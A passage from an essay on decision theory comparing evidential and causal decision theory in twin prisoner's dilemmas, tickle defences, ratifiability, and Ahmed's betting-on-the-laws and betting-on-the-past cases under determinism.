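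Even good self-knowledge may not stop your choice from being evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul Horwich objected that an agent might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. One can also block the defence by stipulating that the twins' choices match nine times in ten even among pairs who have noticed the same inclination in themselves. Eells would have to say that no rational agent could believe this about herself.

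Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, argues that screening off can come too late to help. You want popcorn but are nearly sure that the cinema has sold out. You also believe that the screen flashes a subliminal "POPCORN!!!" if and only if there is some, and that you will almost certainly go only if the signal influences you. Going would be a good sign that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends it, whereas Sobel thinks you should stay in your seat. EDT's recommendation makes you more confident that you will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. If your choice then stops being evidence, you will still go, because by now you expect to find some.

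The twins case avoids this problem because defecting gets you an extra $1,000 however confident you are that the other player will cooperate. If self-knowledge screens off your choice at any point before you act, EDT implies that you should defect.

### Twins who finish the same thought

Eells assumed that the common cause doesn't work by changing the agent's decision rule. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023), Eells thought a rational agent would believe that her training, genes and other sources of her rationality influence how she evaluates her options far more than the common cause does. This is plausible when the common cause is a smoking gene, but for twins, the sources of their rationality are the common cause.

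Suppose you notice yourself leaning towards cooperating, and you know that your twin is leaning the same way. Each of you then reflects once more and has a 20 percent chance of switching. How much evidence your final choice gives you about your twin's depends on whether the two of you reflect alike.

| How the twins' last reflections are related | Chance that the other cooperates if you cooperate | Chance that the other cooperates if you defect | EDT's advice |
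|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 0.8 | 0.8 | Defect |
| **Identical half the time, otherwise independent** | 0.9 | 0.4 | Cooperate |
| **Always identical** | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |

Knowing which way you lean screens off your choice from your twin's only in the first row. In the other rows, the twins still share some of the reasoning that leads from the inclination to the choice. Hofstadter's objection to Scott Buresh also applies here, since you can't get ahead of your twin by examining yourself when your twin is doing the same.

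The earlier table, in which EDT recommends defecting once you know what the shared reasoning favours, therefore applies only if the shared reasoning is over. After that, only independent slips can make the two players differ. If you use the table to work out that you should defect, you are still reasoning, and your twin may be working out the same thing. When both players run the same process to the end, what they know before the end need not settle the answer, so their reasoning can stay matched until they choose.

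The tickle defence works better for people who are only loosely similar. Gallow discusses José Luis Bermúdez's view that in realistic cases you can get all the readily available information before you decide, so your act tells you nothing new. For example, a voter who already knows how strongly she and people like her feel about the election may learn little from her own trip to the polls about whether they will go too. Price also thinks evidential theorists should side with causal theorists in realistic cases.

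Knowing your motives isn't always enough to change EDT's recommendation, though, even if it absorbs most of the evidence your choice provides. Suppose you face the dilemma with a colleague, whose chance of cooperating is 0.68 if you cooperate and 0.32 if you defect. Once you take into account how much you care about fairness, these become 0.62 and 0.60. At Lewis's stakes, the remaining gap of 0.02 is worth $20,000 to you, so EDT still recommends giving up the thousand. If you stood to gain $200,000 by defecting instead, examining your motives would change EDT's recommendation from cooperating to defecting.

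### Decisions you would stand by

In the early 1980s, Jeffrey tried another way of bringing EDT closer to CDT, proposing that you should make only ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if, supposing you have finally made it, carrying it out looks at least as good as doing anything else. The definition separates deciding from acting, since something might stop you from doing what you decided.

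Suppose your decision matches the other player's choice nine times in ten, and any slip between your decision and your act is independent of that choice. If you have decided to cooperate, the other player has a 0.9 chance of cooperating whatever you then do. You can expect $900,000 from carrying out your decision and $901,000 from slipping into defection, so cooperating isn't ratifiable. If you have decided to defect, you can expect $101,000 from carrying out your decision and $100,000 from slipping into cooperation, so defecting is the only ratifiable decision.

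The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which anything that made you slip would probably make the other prisoner slip too. If you decided to defect but found yourself cooperating, that would be a sign that the other prisoner was also cooperating. In this variant, cooperating is ratifiable and defecting is not. Jeffrey, who was sure that defecting was still right, had abandoned his proposal by 1983.

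Sobel finds the variant far-fetched because a stroke or a dose of truth serum that changed what one prisoner did would be unlikely to affect the other too. That is true of human prisoners, but it is easy to imagine copies of a program sharing such slips. If a bug sometimes turns a decision to defect into an act of cooperation, it will affect two copies with the same inputs at the same moment.

Even without shared slips, Jeffrey's test seems to start too late, after the prisoner has decided. Jeffrey wrote that a prisoner who knows his own decision knows nearly as much about the other's choice as he will know after acting, which explains why the act adds no evidence. But if a twin is still deliberating, whatever she decides will be evidence of what her twin decides.

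Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a more exact definition that doesn't mention slips. An act A is ratifiable if no alternative B has a higher causal expected utility when you update your beliefs on the supposition that you perform A, that is, if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every B. By this definition, defecting is the only ratifiable act for twins, however alike they are. But it compares the two acts while holding the other player's choice fixed, so an evidential theorist who rejects that comparison has no reason to accept the test.

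### Changing your mind about what you will do

Jeffrey later questioned whether Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. In *Decision*, he points out that their descriptions often fix how likely you are to perform each act. Let p and p′ be the probabilities that the other player cooperates if you cooperate and if you defect, and let q be the probability that you cooperate if the other player does. Then:

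P(you cooperate) / P(you defect) = q × p′ / ((1 − q) × p)

If p and q are both 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, this ratio is 1, so you must think you are exactly 50 percent likely to cooperate. But as you make up your mind, that probability should move towards 0 or 1, so at least one of the other figures has to change. (This assumes that you can have probabilities for your own act while deciding, which some philosophers deny.)

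Jeffrey concluded that such problems are bogus, but one can also treat the figures as describing your beliefs when you start deliberating. If p and p′ then stay at 0.9 and 0.1 and only q changes, EDT still recommends cooperation. The tickle defence requires p and p′ to move towards each other as you learn about yourself. Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 corresponds to a gap of only 0.001, so self-knowledge has to remove nearly all of the initial gap of 0.8 for the defence to work.

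In 1982, Skyrms modelled this process and found that it often stops short of certainty. In his model, you become more confident that you will perform whichever act currently has the higher evidential value, and the gap shrinks to zero as you become certain of either act. If you start out leaning towards cooperating, the gap shrinks as your confidence grows, until it reaches 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If the gap is always proportional to the product of the two acts' probabilities, you get stuck when you are about 99.97 percent sure that you will cooperate. You end up certain to defect only if you start out more than about 99.97 percent sure that you will defect. Skyrms wrote that in Newcomb's problem, an agent who gets stuck near cooperation's counterpart, one-boxing, is nearly sure that she should take one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

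Eells responded in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that this adds something to EDT, because urgency isn't part of the preferences EDT uses. He instead lets the gap keep shrinking even when the two acts look equally good. He argues that an agent who stops at that point still has something to learn, because her act and the state of the world are still correlated.

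A twin who deliberated in this way might at first become more confident that she would cooperate. But as she learned more about her own attitudes, the gap would fall below 0.001 and defecting would look better. Her confidence that she would cooperate would then fall until she was certain she would defect. Huttegger shows that this happens in Newcomb's problem wherever the agent starts, and the same calculation applies to the twins' payoffs.

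The result doesn't extend to every problem on which the theories disagree. Khan applies Huttegger's model to a case in which Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. Fleeing to Aleppo has a small cost. If the two conditional probabilities move towards each other at the same rate, where you end up depends on your initial beliefs. Some causal theorists recommend fleeing with probability 0.474, but the model reaches that answer only under very specific conditions.

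The problem for twins is that Huttegger assumes the gap keeps shrinking. He accepts that it may not if a predictor knows more about how you decide than you do. He thinks it will close for an agent who acts with "integrity", meaning that she bases her choice only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. An agent whose self-knowledge leaves a gap must believe that something else is influencing her.

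Exact twins seem to be a counterexample. Each twin chooses from credences, utilities and a rule that she endorses, and their choices match because these are the same for both, not because of any hidden influence. So the twins can have integrity in Huttegger's sense and still find that each one's choice is evidence about the other's.

Skyrms supports this with a proof about a demon who rewards you if it has correctly predicted which of two acts you will choose. You are certain that its prediction is correct, so you give a mismatch between prediction and act a probability of zero. Skyrms argues that deliberation alone can't coherently raise that probability. If it did, someone could get a bet on a mismatch from you for nothing at the start and sell it back to you later for a profit, whatever happened. So if your beliefs also change continuously, EDT's values stay the same until you finish deliberating,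 and no coherent and continuous model of deliberation can make EDT and CDT agree in every case.

Twins who are certain to match are in the same position. Throughout their deliberation, EDT values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000. At the end, each twin is certain what both will do, so the act she has ruled out has probability zero and she can no longer condition on it. For twins who match only nine times in ten, mismatches are possible from the start, and the proof does not rule out the gap closing in the way Huttegger describes.

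Someone who knows how she makes decisions can even be certain of her choice before she starts deliberating. Skyrms shows that in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, someone who is sure that she will maximise causal expected utility must already be certain that she will take both boxes. A twin who is sure of the same thing must likewise be certain that both players will defect. But if she is sure that she follows EDT and that the choices will match, she must be certain that both will cooperate.

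## Choices that the past and the laws already settle

A twin who doesn't know what she will choose may still believe that the distant past and the laws of nature have settled it. CDT requires her to hold fixed whatever her choice can't affect, including the laws and the distant past. But under determinism, the laws and the past together entail what she does, so she can't consistently hold both fixed while supposing that she does something else.

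On Lewis's 1979 account of counterfactuals, the nearest world in which you choose differently matches ours until shortly before the choice. Then a small violation of our laws, which he called a miracle, changes your choice. Lewis was a compatibilist, and *Counterfactuals in Branching Time* (2021) explains that he accepted that a law would have failed if you had acted otherwise. This doesn't mean you can break laws, because the miracle could come before your act, and your act wouldn't cause it.

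Causal modellers face the same choice. According to *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), an intervention changes a model's laws and keeps its background conditions, while a backtracking counterfactual does the reverse.

In most decisions, it doesn't matter whether you hold the past or the laws fixed. An umbrella, for example, will keep you dry either way. In 2013 and 2014, Ahmed published two cases in which it does matter, because the agent is betting on the laws or on the past.

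### Betting on the Laws

Let L be the claim that a particular deterministic system of laws is true. You have excellent evidence for L and are almost certain of it. You must endorse it or deny it, and you care only about the prize. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, sets the prize at a dollar:

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorse L** | $1 | $0 |
| **Deny L** | $0 | $1 |

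It seems obvious that you should endorse L. But CDT, combined with Lewis's account of counterfactuals, permits you to deny it:

1. Suppose you endorse L and it is true, so you win. If you had denied it, the past would have been the same until just before you chose. That past and L together lead to your endorsing L, so L would have been false, and you would have won by denying it.
2. Now suppose you deny L but would have won by endorsing it. In the nearest world where you endorse it, L is true, and the past leads by those laws to your endorsement. Our world shares that past. If L were true here, you would have endorsed it. You didn't, so L is false and you win by denying it.
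3. So whenever endorsing L would win, denying it would win too. The probability that denying would win is therefore at least as high.

CDT even requires you to deny L if you have any credence that L is false and would be false whatever you did. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) call L "modally fragile" because, on Lewis's account, a true deterministic law would have been false if you had acted otherwise.

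In *Decision-making under determinism*, a 2014 blog post, Schwarz imagines someone who has just denied L being asked by a colleague whether she believes the evidence. She would have to reply that she does believe L, but that L would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she had no way of telling the truth.

### Betting on the Past

In Ahmed's other case, H describes the exact physical state of the world at some time in the distant past. You are almost certain of L. You also know that H and L together entail that you will take Bet 1, and that if H is false, L entails that you will take Bet 2. You must take one of them:

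| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| **Bet 2** | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

If you take Bet 1, H is almost certainly true and you win a dollar. If you take Bet 2, H is almost certainly false and you lose a dollar. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at about $1 and Bet 2 at about −$1.

CDT holds H fixed because H is about the past. If your probability for H is h, Bet 1 is worth 11h − 10 dollars and Bet 2 is worth 11h − 1. So CDT recommends Bet 2, which is worth $9 more whatever h is. But you can win $10 only if L is false. If you were certain of L, CDT would recommend a bet you would be sure to lose over one you would be sure to win. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares a similar choice to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

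Schwarz doesn't find this so obvious, and argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that people may be confusing the case with easier ones. If H were only the claim that the past causes you to take Bet 1, you could make H false by taking Bet 2, and CDT would recommend Bet 1. CDT would also recommend Bet 1 if the bookmaker settled the bets by watching which one you took, because the payoff would then depend on your act. In the strict version, H is a claim about the physical state of the world thousands of years ago. Schwarz thinks this version is just like Newcomb's problem, with H as the prediction, and is inclined to side with CDT. Schwarz considers Betting on the Laws the serious challenge.

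This defence is reasonable if there is some chance that L is false, but much less convincing if you are certain of L, because you then know that Bet 2 can't win.

### Letting the past vary

The philosopher Cian Dorr instead argues that if you had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have differed in microscopic details. He imagines Frank, who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had handed Frank some water during a debate, the law would have been false and his life's work mistaken. This conditional sounds absurd, and on Dorr's account it is false.

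CDT gives the intuitive answer in both of Ahmed's cases if it uses Dorr's counterfactuals. But Williamson and Sandgren show that a similar problem arises when the bet is about history. Suppose you are sure of determinism, have excellent evidence that the universe was once in a certain state, and must endorse or deny the claim that it was. If the past would have been different had you denied the claim, denying it would have been no worse. So CDT permits you to bet against well-established history instead of well-established laws.

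Schwarz's 2014 post describes a bet that causes trouble for EDT as well. You have strong evidence for both L and a claim about the past, and must endorse or deny their conjunction. The two claims together entail that you will endorse it, so if you deny it, at least one of them is false and your denial is true. Even if you are 99 percent confident of the conjunction, EDT recommends denying it unless you are certain that endorsing it would be correct. An evidential theorist can accept this, since denying the conjunction is never wrong, but the advice is still strange when you have such good evidence for it.

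### Elga's proof

The difficulty doesn't depend on the details of Lewis's or Dorr's account. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) considers all theories that value an option by what you should expect on the supposition that you take it. Each theory has a rule for turning your present probabilities into the ones you use under that supposition. EDT's rule is conditioning, and the standard versions of CDT use other rules. Elga's proof applies to any such rule, as long as the theory uses the same one in every decision.

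Elga compares two problems faced by agents with the same probabilities. In one, you endorse L by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down. As before, you care only about being right, and you think L more likely than not. In the other, you care about something else. Let H now be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that you raise your hand. You greatly want H to be true, which is worth M to you, and slightly prefer to keep your hand down, which is worth T:

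| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise your hand** | M | 0 |
| **Keep it down** | M + T | T |

This is Newcomb's problem with H in place of the million. A causal theorist will want to keep her hand down here, whatever the sizes of M and T, and to raise it in the first problem. No single rule allows both:

1. If you raise your hand and L is true, H must be true. So on the supposition that you raise your hand, L is at most as probable as H.
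2. Keeping your hand down must be better in the second problem even if M is enormous and T is tiny. So H can't be more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand than on the supposition that you keep it down.
3. If you keep your hand down and H is true, L must be false. So on the supposition that you keep your hand down, H is at most as probable as the falsity of L.
4. It follows that endorsing L is no more likely to be correct than denying it, so you have no reason to endorse it.

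For example, suppose CDT fixes the probability of H at 0.5. Then endorsing L has at most a 0.5 chance of being correct, and denying it has at least a 0.5 chance, however confident you are of L.

Elga also shows that you can't solve the problem by holding the probabilities of both H and L fixed. L could then be no more probable than either H or not-H, so its probability couldn't exceed one half. But you started out thinking L more likely than not.

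A causal theorist must therefore give up at least one of three things: endorsing L, keeping her hand down in the second problem, or using a single rule of supposition. Elga finds all three attractive and doesn't say which to give up.

### Keeping the past and the laws

Williamson and Sandgren prefer to keep both the past and the laws fixed, and to drop the assumption that the nearest world in which you act differently is a possible one. Suppose the past and the laws settle that you endorse L. The nearest world in which you deny L still has the same past and laws. That world is impossible, but some impossible worlds resemble ours more than others. The nearest one contains just enough impossibility to let you act differently, and is otherwise as much like a possible world as it can be. Endorsing L then wins exactly when L is true.

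Schwarz suggested something similar in 2014 but worried about how to value a contradictory outcome. Williamson and Sandgren answer that its value depends on the outcome you care about, such as whether you win the bet. Their answer works for a simple bet, but it means accepting that not everything that follows from what would have happened would also have happened.

Williamson and Sandgren offer another solution for people who dislike impossible worlds. Scientists who argue about the laws are arguing about the laws of this world, so we can read a bet on L as a bet on whether the actual world obeys L. Some nearby world in which you deny L may break those laws, but this doesn't change whether our world obeys them. An opponent could insist that the bet concerns the laws of whichever world you would be in after choosing. They reply that such a bet wouldn't present a genuine decision, because your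 choice would change the facts about what each option would achieve.

Gallow's 2022 paper *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* proposes an account of counterfactuals to avoid both a violation of the laws and a different past. The drawback of any such account is that no possible world contains the same past, the same laws and a different act, even if each of them would be the case if you chose otherwise.

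Repairing CDT in this way also brings back Ahmed's other problem. If H would still have been true whichever bet you took, Bet 2 is again $9 better. In a simpler example from Williamson and Sandgren, you are about to endorse L when a physicist friend tells you that the truth of L would determine that you don't endorse it. You are as confident of L as before, so on the repaired theory you should still endorse it, although you now know that if you endorse L, it is false.

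### Ignoring what the laws rule out

Some causal theorists, including James Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel, respond that these cases aren't real decisions. If the past and the laws leave you only one option, there is nothing for a decision theory to advise you about. Joyce limits this reply to problems whose payoffs depend on facts that settle your act, so it doesn't imply that determinism rules out ordinary decisions.

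Even the limited reply seems too strong. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe an option that costs you $100 if one past state led you to take it and earns you $200 if another did. Barbara is practically certain of the costly state and Ian of the profitable one, so they should surely get different advice. Kment adds a bet on determinism. Betting that determinism is true wins a million dollars if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting that it is false loses a million dollars if it is true and wins one dollar otherwise. On the view that only an undetermined choice is a real one, you should set aside the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it for the dollar, even if you are almost certain that it is true.

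Sandgren and Williamson's solution, Selective Causal Decision Theory, adds a step before CDT's calculation. For each option, you discard the outcomes that you know would violate the laws of nature and adjust your probabilities for the rest. Their example is Simone, who is 99 percent confident of a claim about the past. If she bets on the claim, she wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if the claim is true, the laws determine that she won't bet. Under CDT, using her initial confidence, the bet is worth about $9,900. But winning the car would violate the laws, so under Selective CDT that outcome is discarded and the bet is worth −$10.

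If you are certain of L, the same step leaves Bet 1 worth $1 and Bet 2 worth −$1. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know of any combination of choice and prediction that would violate the laws, so Selective CDT still recommends taking both boxes. To discard an outcome, you need to know that the laws rule it out, not just believe in determinism.

Combining this step with one of Williamson and Sandgren's repairs gives the intuitive answers to both of Ahmed's cases. But Kment objects that it fails when the outcomes also depend on chance. Suppose that yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40 percent chance of landing heads. Raising your arm wins a dollar if the coin landed heads or the past and the laws determined that you would keep your arm down. Keeping it down wins a dollar if the coin landed tails and the past and the laws determined that you would keep it down. You are certain of determinism,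 so you know that raising your arm can win only if the coin landed heads, and that keeping it down will win if the coin landed tails. You should keep it down, because that gives you a 60 percent chance of winning instead of 40 percent. But with either act, you could win or lose without violating the laws, so Kment argues that Selective CDT discards nothing and recommends raising your arm.

### Kment's mixture of EDT and CDT

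Kment's own theory goes further, holding that you should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. If you are certain that those facts settle what you do, this assumption implies that you will perform the act, so you condition on the act as in EDT. If you are certain that they leave both options open, the assumption adds no information, so you calculate as in CDT. If you are unsure, you take a weighted average of the two results.

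The theory recommends Bet 1 and usually recommends endorsing laws you believe in. It also changes the advice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and you think the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. If you are certain that the past and the laws settle your choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If you are certain that they don't, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

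So on Kment's theory, a tiny change in belief can reverse what you should do. If you believe that the past and the laws give one of your options a 99.99 percent chance without settling which you choose, you should take both boxes, and this holds however many nines you add. But if you become certain that the chance is 100 percent, you should take only the closed box. Kment replies that the jump is reasonable because your probabilities for what is in the box, given that an act is compatible with the past and the laws, also jump at that point. This explains the source of the discontinuity, but it won't satisfy anyone who doubts that such a small difference should matter so much.

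Kment also accepts a surprising exception about betting on laws. Suppose you know that one of three things is true, with these probabilities:

| What is true | Probability |
|---|---|
| **L is true, and determines that you deny it** | 60% |
| **L is true, and determines that you endorse it** | 10% |
| **L is false, and the true laws leave both options open** | 30% |

You are 70 percent confident of L. Endorsing L is compatible only with the last two rows, where it has a one in four chance of being true. Denying L is compatible only with the first and last rows, where it has a one in three chance of being false. So on Kment's theory, you should deny L. Kment thinks this is plausible on reflection, but many causal theorists will be reluctant to deny something they are 70 percent confident of. In Kment's version of the case, EDT implies that you should endorse L.

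### Using different suppositions in different problems

Elga's proof requires the same rule of supposition for every decision. McNamara rejects this requirement because what we hold fixed in ordinary counterfactuals depends on context. In W. V. Quine's example, we might say that if Caesar had fought in the Korean War, he would have used nuclear weapons, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we hold fixed modern weapons or the weapons he knew.

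In each decision, McNamara's version of CDT holds fixed the answer to a question about background facts that your act can't cause. Every possible answer must be compatible with every option. In Betting on the Laws, the question is whether L is true, so you should endorse L. In Newcomb's problem, it is how much money is in the closed box, so you should take both boxes.

Betting on the Past raises two competing questions. One is whether H is true. The other is whether L is true and, if it isn't, whether H is. If L is true, Bet 1 wins a dollar and Bet 2 loses one, so Bet 2 no longer dominates. You can't hold the answers to both questions fixed while changing your bet. McNamara proposes falling back on the most detailed question that is coarser than both. Here that question has only one answer, so you hold nothing fixed, and the theory implies, as EDT does, that you should take Bet 1.

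The proposal depends on which questions you may treat as having fixed answers. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box looks better if you hold fixed whether the predictor is right. McNamara replies that this question isn't causally independent of your choice, because you could make the prediction wrong. That is a good reply for an ordinary predictor, but it is less convincing if the past and the laws guarantee that the prediction is right.

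Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* challenges a different part of Elga's argument, the assumption that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems. The prizes may affect what she expects to do. If she sees that endorsing L pays, she will become more confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. In the other problem, she may become confident that she will keep her hand down. If her probabilities differ between the problems, Elga's inequalities don't contradict each other.

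This answers the proof as Elga states it, but different probabilities alone can't make CDT recommend endorsing L. If you hold H fixed within the first problem, then whatever probability you give H, endorsing L is at most that likely to be correct, and denying L is at least that likely. A causal theorist must therefore also stop holding H fixed when she bets on the laws, which is the kind of change McNamara makes.

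### What the repairs imply for the twins

In Ahmed's Betting on the Past, the payoff depends on a fact that, together with the laws of nature, settles your own act, whereas in the ordinary twin dilemma it depends on someone else's act. If the players match nine times in ten, then under the same laws you can cooperate while the other player defects. You may believe that the past and the laws have settled both choices, but you don't know which combinations they rule out.

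A causal theorist can therefore correct her advice about the bets and still defect against an ordinary twin. Selective CDT discards none of the four outcomes of the game with the twin. In McNamara's theory, the natural question is what the other player does, and either answer is compatible with either of her options.

Carlsmith's exact copies are different, because you know that the laws rule out a mismatch unless a machine malfunctions. If you are certain that neither machine will malfunction, Selective CDT should discard the two mismatched outcomes, leaving $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting. McNamara's theory gives the same result for a different reason. You can't hold the copy's cooperation fixed while you defect, because you are certain that combination won't happen. With nothing to hold fixed, you calculate as in EDT.

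Letting the past vary, as Dorr does, needn't make your copy's choice vary with yours. A stray particle that flipped a bit in your machine could change your choice without changing your copy's. If that is what happens in the nearest world in which you defect, the copy still cooperates there. For the copy to defect too, the change would have to alter the program you share.

The table applies each theory's rule to the bets and to the twins, assuming that the exact copies are certain neither machine will malfunction.

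| | Betting on the Laws | Betting on the Past | Twins who match nine times in ten | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals** | May deny L | Bet 2 | Defect | Defect |
| **CDT with impossible worlds** | Endorse L | Bet 2 | Defect | Defect |
| **Selective CDT with impossible worlds** | Endorse L | Bet 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| **McNamara's theory** | Endorse L | Bet 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
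| **Kment's theory, if you are certain that your act is determined** | Usually endorse L | Bet 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **EDT** | Endorse L | Bet 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Kment's theory is the only one of these revisions of CDT that recommends cooperating with an imperfect twin. Suppose you think you are equally likely to cooperate or defect, and you expect your twin's choice to match yours at the same rate whether or not determinism is true. The theory then recommends cooperating even if your credence that the past and the laws have settled your choice is only about a quarter of one percent.

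None of these theories implies that your choice causes your copy's. Selective CDT leaves the copy's choice causally independent of yours and disregards the outcomes in which they differ. McNamara's theory goes a little further by implying that the copy would have defected if you had. Leslie needed this counterfactual for his claim to control his double, and a causal theorist can now accept the counterfactual without accepting backward causation or quasi-causation.

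But this agreement with Leslie is fragile. Suppose you learn that one of the machines has a one in a billion chance of malfunctioning. A mismatch is now lawful, though extremely unlikely. McNamara's theory then recommends defecting, and so does Selective CDT if you can discard an outcome only when you are certain it would violate the laws. Sandgren and Williamson also consider letting you discard an outcome when you are confident enough that it would violate the laws. The recommendation would then switch at some other level of confidence instead of at one in a billion. Under EDT, the same news lowers the value of cooperating by a tenth of a cent.

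## Whether acting in a deterministic universe is only learning what happens

Causal theorists accuse evidential theorists of managing the news, because cooperating can't change what the other player does. But if the past and the laws of nature have settled everything, it can seem that no act changes anything, and that by acting you only find out what was going to happen. Choosing an act for its effects would then be no more sensible than choosing it for what it indicates.

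Ahmed argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that EDT leads away from the usual picture of a decision as a fork in a road, with one past behind us and several futures ahead. Under deterministic laws, two different futures can't follow from exactly the same past, so Ahmed thinks we should see decisions as "choices between roads that were separate all along". The pasts usually differ only in microscopic details that nobody cares about, but in Betting on the Past the payoff depends on those details.

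Carlsmith reaches a similar view through compatibilism. Suppose someone copies you on Monday and both copies choose on Friday. Your program's state on Monday and its later inputs already determine your choice. If you cooperate on Friday, it will always have been true that Monday's program leads to cooperating on those inputs. You could check by running an untouched copy from Monday on the same inputs. Carlsmith thinks you control both the past and the future in the sense that matters for choosing. You can't change the past the way you might replace the milk in your fridge with juice, but in a deterministic world you can't change the future that way either. If you hope that the universe is one in which you eat a sandwich, you can make a sandwich, eat it, and learn that the universe was always like that. He asks why such reasoning should apply only to what you cause.

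*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a 2018 LessWrong post, describes deciding as the experience of discovering which possible world is the actual one. It compares people to passengers turning a steering wheel that isn't attached to anything. For twins who always make the same choice, the post lists two possible worlds, one in which both get $1,000,000 and one in which both get $1,000. On this view, the twins find out which world they live in rather than select it. The post dismisses the condition that their choices are causally independent as "meaningless verbal fluff".

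### From a sandwich to a twin

The argument for treating the sandwich and the twin alike can take this form:

1. The past and the laws settle everything that happens, so it is already fixed whether you will have a sandwich.
2. What is already fixed can't depend on what you do.
3. So whether you will have a sandwich doesn't depend on what you do. Making one only reveals that you were always going to have it.
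4. If you want a sandwich, it is still sensible to make one.
5. So it can be sensible to act for the sake of something that doesn't depend on your act, as long as your act is a sign of it.
6. Your twin's choice is fixed too, and your cooperating is a sign that your twin cooperates.
7. So cooperating for the sake of your twin's cooperation is as sensible as making a sandwich.

A causal theorist who is a compatibilist will reject premise 2. Something can be fixed in advance and still depend on what she does, because her act may be part of how the past leads to it, as it is when she makes the sandwich. She can therefore make the sandwich for that reason and still defect against her twin, whose choice doesn't depend on what she does.

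Carlsmith can't rely on premise 2 either, since he thinks you control whether you have a sandwich. His better argument is that whether you have a sandwich depends on you even if it is fixed in advance, so the fact that your twin's choice is fixed doesn't by itself show that it is independent of you. This is a good reply to anyone who defects only because the other player's choice is already settled. The causal theorist needs to find some other difference between having the sandwich and the twin's choice.

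In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz suggests a way to distinguish bringing something about from learning that it happened. Suppose you want the world to have been in a certain state ten thousand years ago, and lowering your hand would be a sign that it was. Even if the past would have been different had you kept your hand up, the past state doesn't obtain *because* you lowered it, and nobody could praise you for bringing it about. A sandwich you make, by contrast, does exist because you made it. An evidential theorist can reply that you wanted the past state, not the praise. The causal theorist can still build on the difference if she can explain what "because" means in a deterministic world.

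### Where a change spreads

Deterministic systems still have causal structure. If you had left the bread in the cupboard, your plate would have been different, but a kitchen across the street would have been the same. Similarly, if an engineer overwrites the output of one of two deterministic machines, the other machine doesn't change.

One reader of the LessWrong post objected that agents are control systems, which experiments can detect in living things and some machines. Real steering wheels also exist, and their designers aren't wasting their effort. Another reader showed how decisions could be causes without interfering with the underlying physics. Let l be the exact physical state of the world, T(l) the state that follows it, and f(l) a coarser description, such as "she decides to have lunch". The laws at the coarser level may allow several states to follow f(l), and the two levels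 are consistent if f(T(l)) is always one of them.

The post's author conceded that an agent's decision can cause a change in the world, in the same sense that compressing a gas causes it to heat up. That makes it hard to maintain that the agent has no control over what happens.

Fundamental physics doesn't identify causes. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, imagines 26 billiard balls bouncing off one another. Given the position and velocity of every ball at one time, Newton's laws give their positions and velocities at another. The laws don't single out ball A's movement as the cause of ball B's. Nor can you work out B's path from A and B alone, because another ball might get in the way. The laws work both forwards and backwards in time, so if you suppose that B had moved differently and apply them backwards, the past changes too. To confine the change to the future,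 you have to hold the earlier state fixed, apart from some small change. The causal theorist must explain why a person making a decision should do that.

### Why we act for the future and not the past

Suppose you hold a ticket for a lottery drawn yesterday, and you haven't heard the result. In *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, Price and Weslake ask why it would be absurd to do something today to make it more likely that you won. Hume defined a cause as coming before its effect, but, as with Dummett's "Click!", that definition doesn't explain why you should care whether an act counts as a cause. Price and Weslake want an account of the direction of causation that also explains why that direction matters to someone making a choice.

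Their explanation starts with an example about evidence. If you found a silver medallion on a beach with the tiny inscription "CG 1753", it could be strong evidence that an old sailor called Captain Greybeard died there. But if you had engraved the inscription yourself, it wouldn't be evidence about him at all. Acts are similar, because your deliberation comes just before your act and gives it an unusual history, which weakens it as evidence about earlier events. Nothing similar weakens it as evidence about later ones.

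Price and Weslake think the direction of causation reflects our position as agents who deliberate before we act, much as "near" and "far" reflect where we stand. They suggest that treating the past as fixed is a useful rule of "folk physics" that could fail in rare cases.

Fernandes gives a more exact account of causation. Roughly, A causes B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in "proper deliberation", would be good evidence of B. For example, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if her decision to take it in order to stay dry is good evidence that she will. Fernandes follows Price in arguing that deliberation undermines the evidence an act gives about the past. She attributes the fact that deliberation comes before decision to an asymmetry in what we can know, which she traces to statistical physics.

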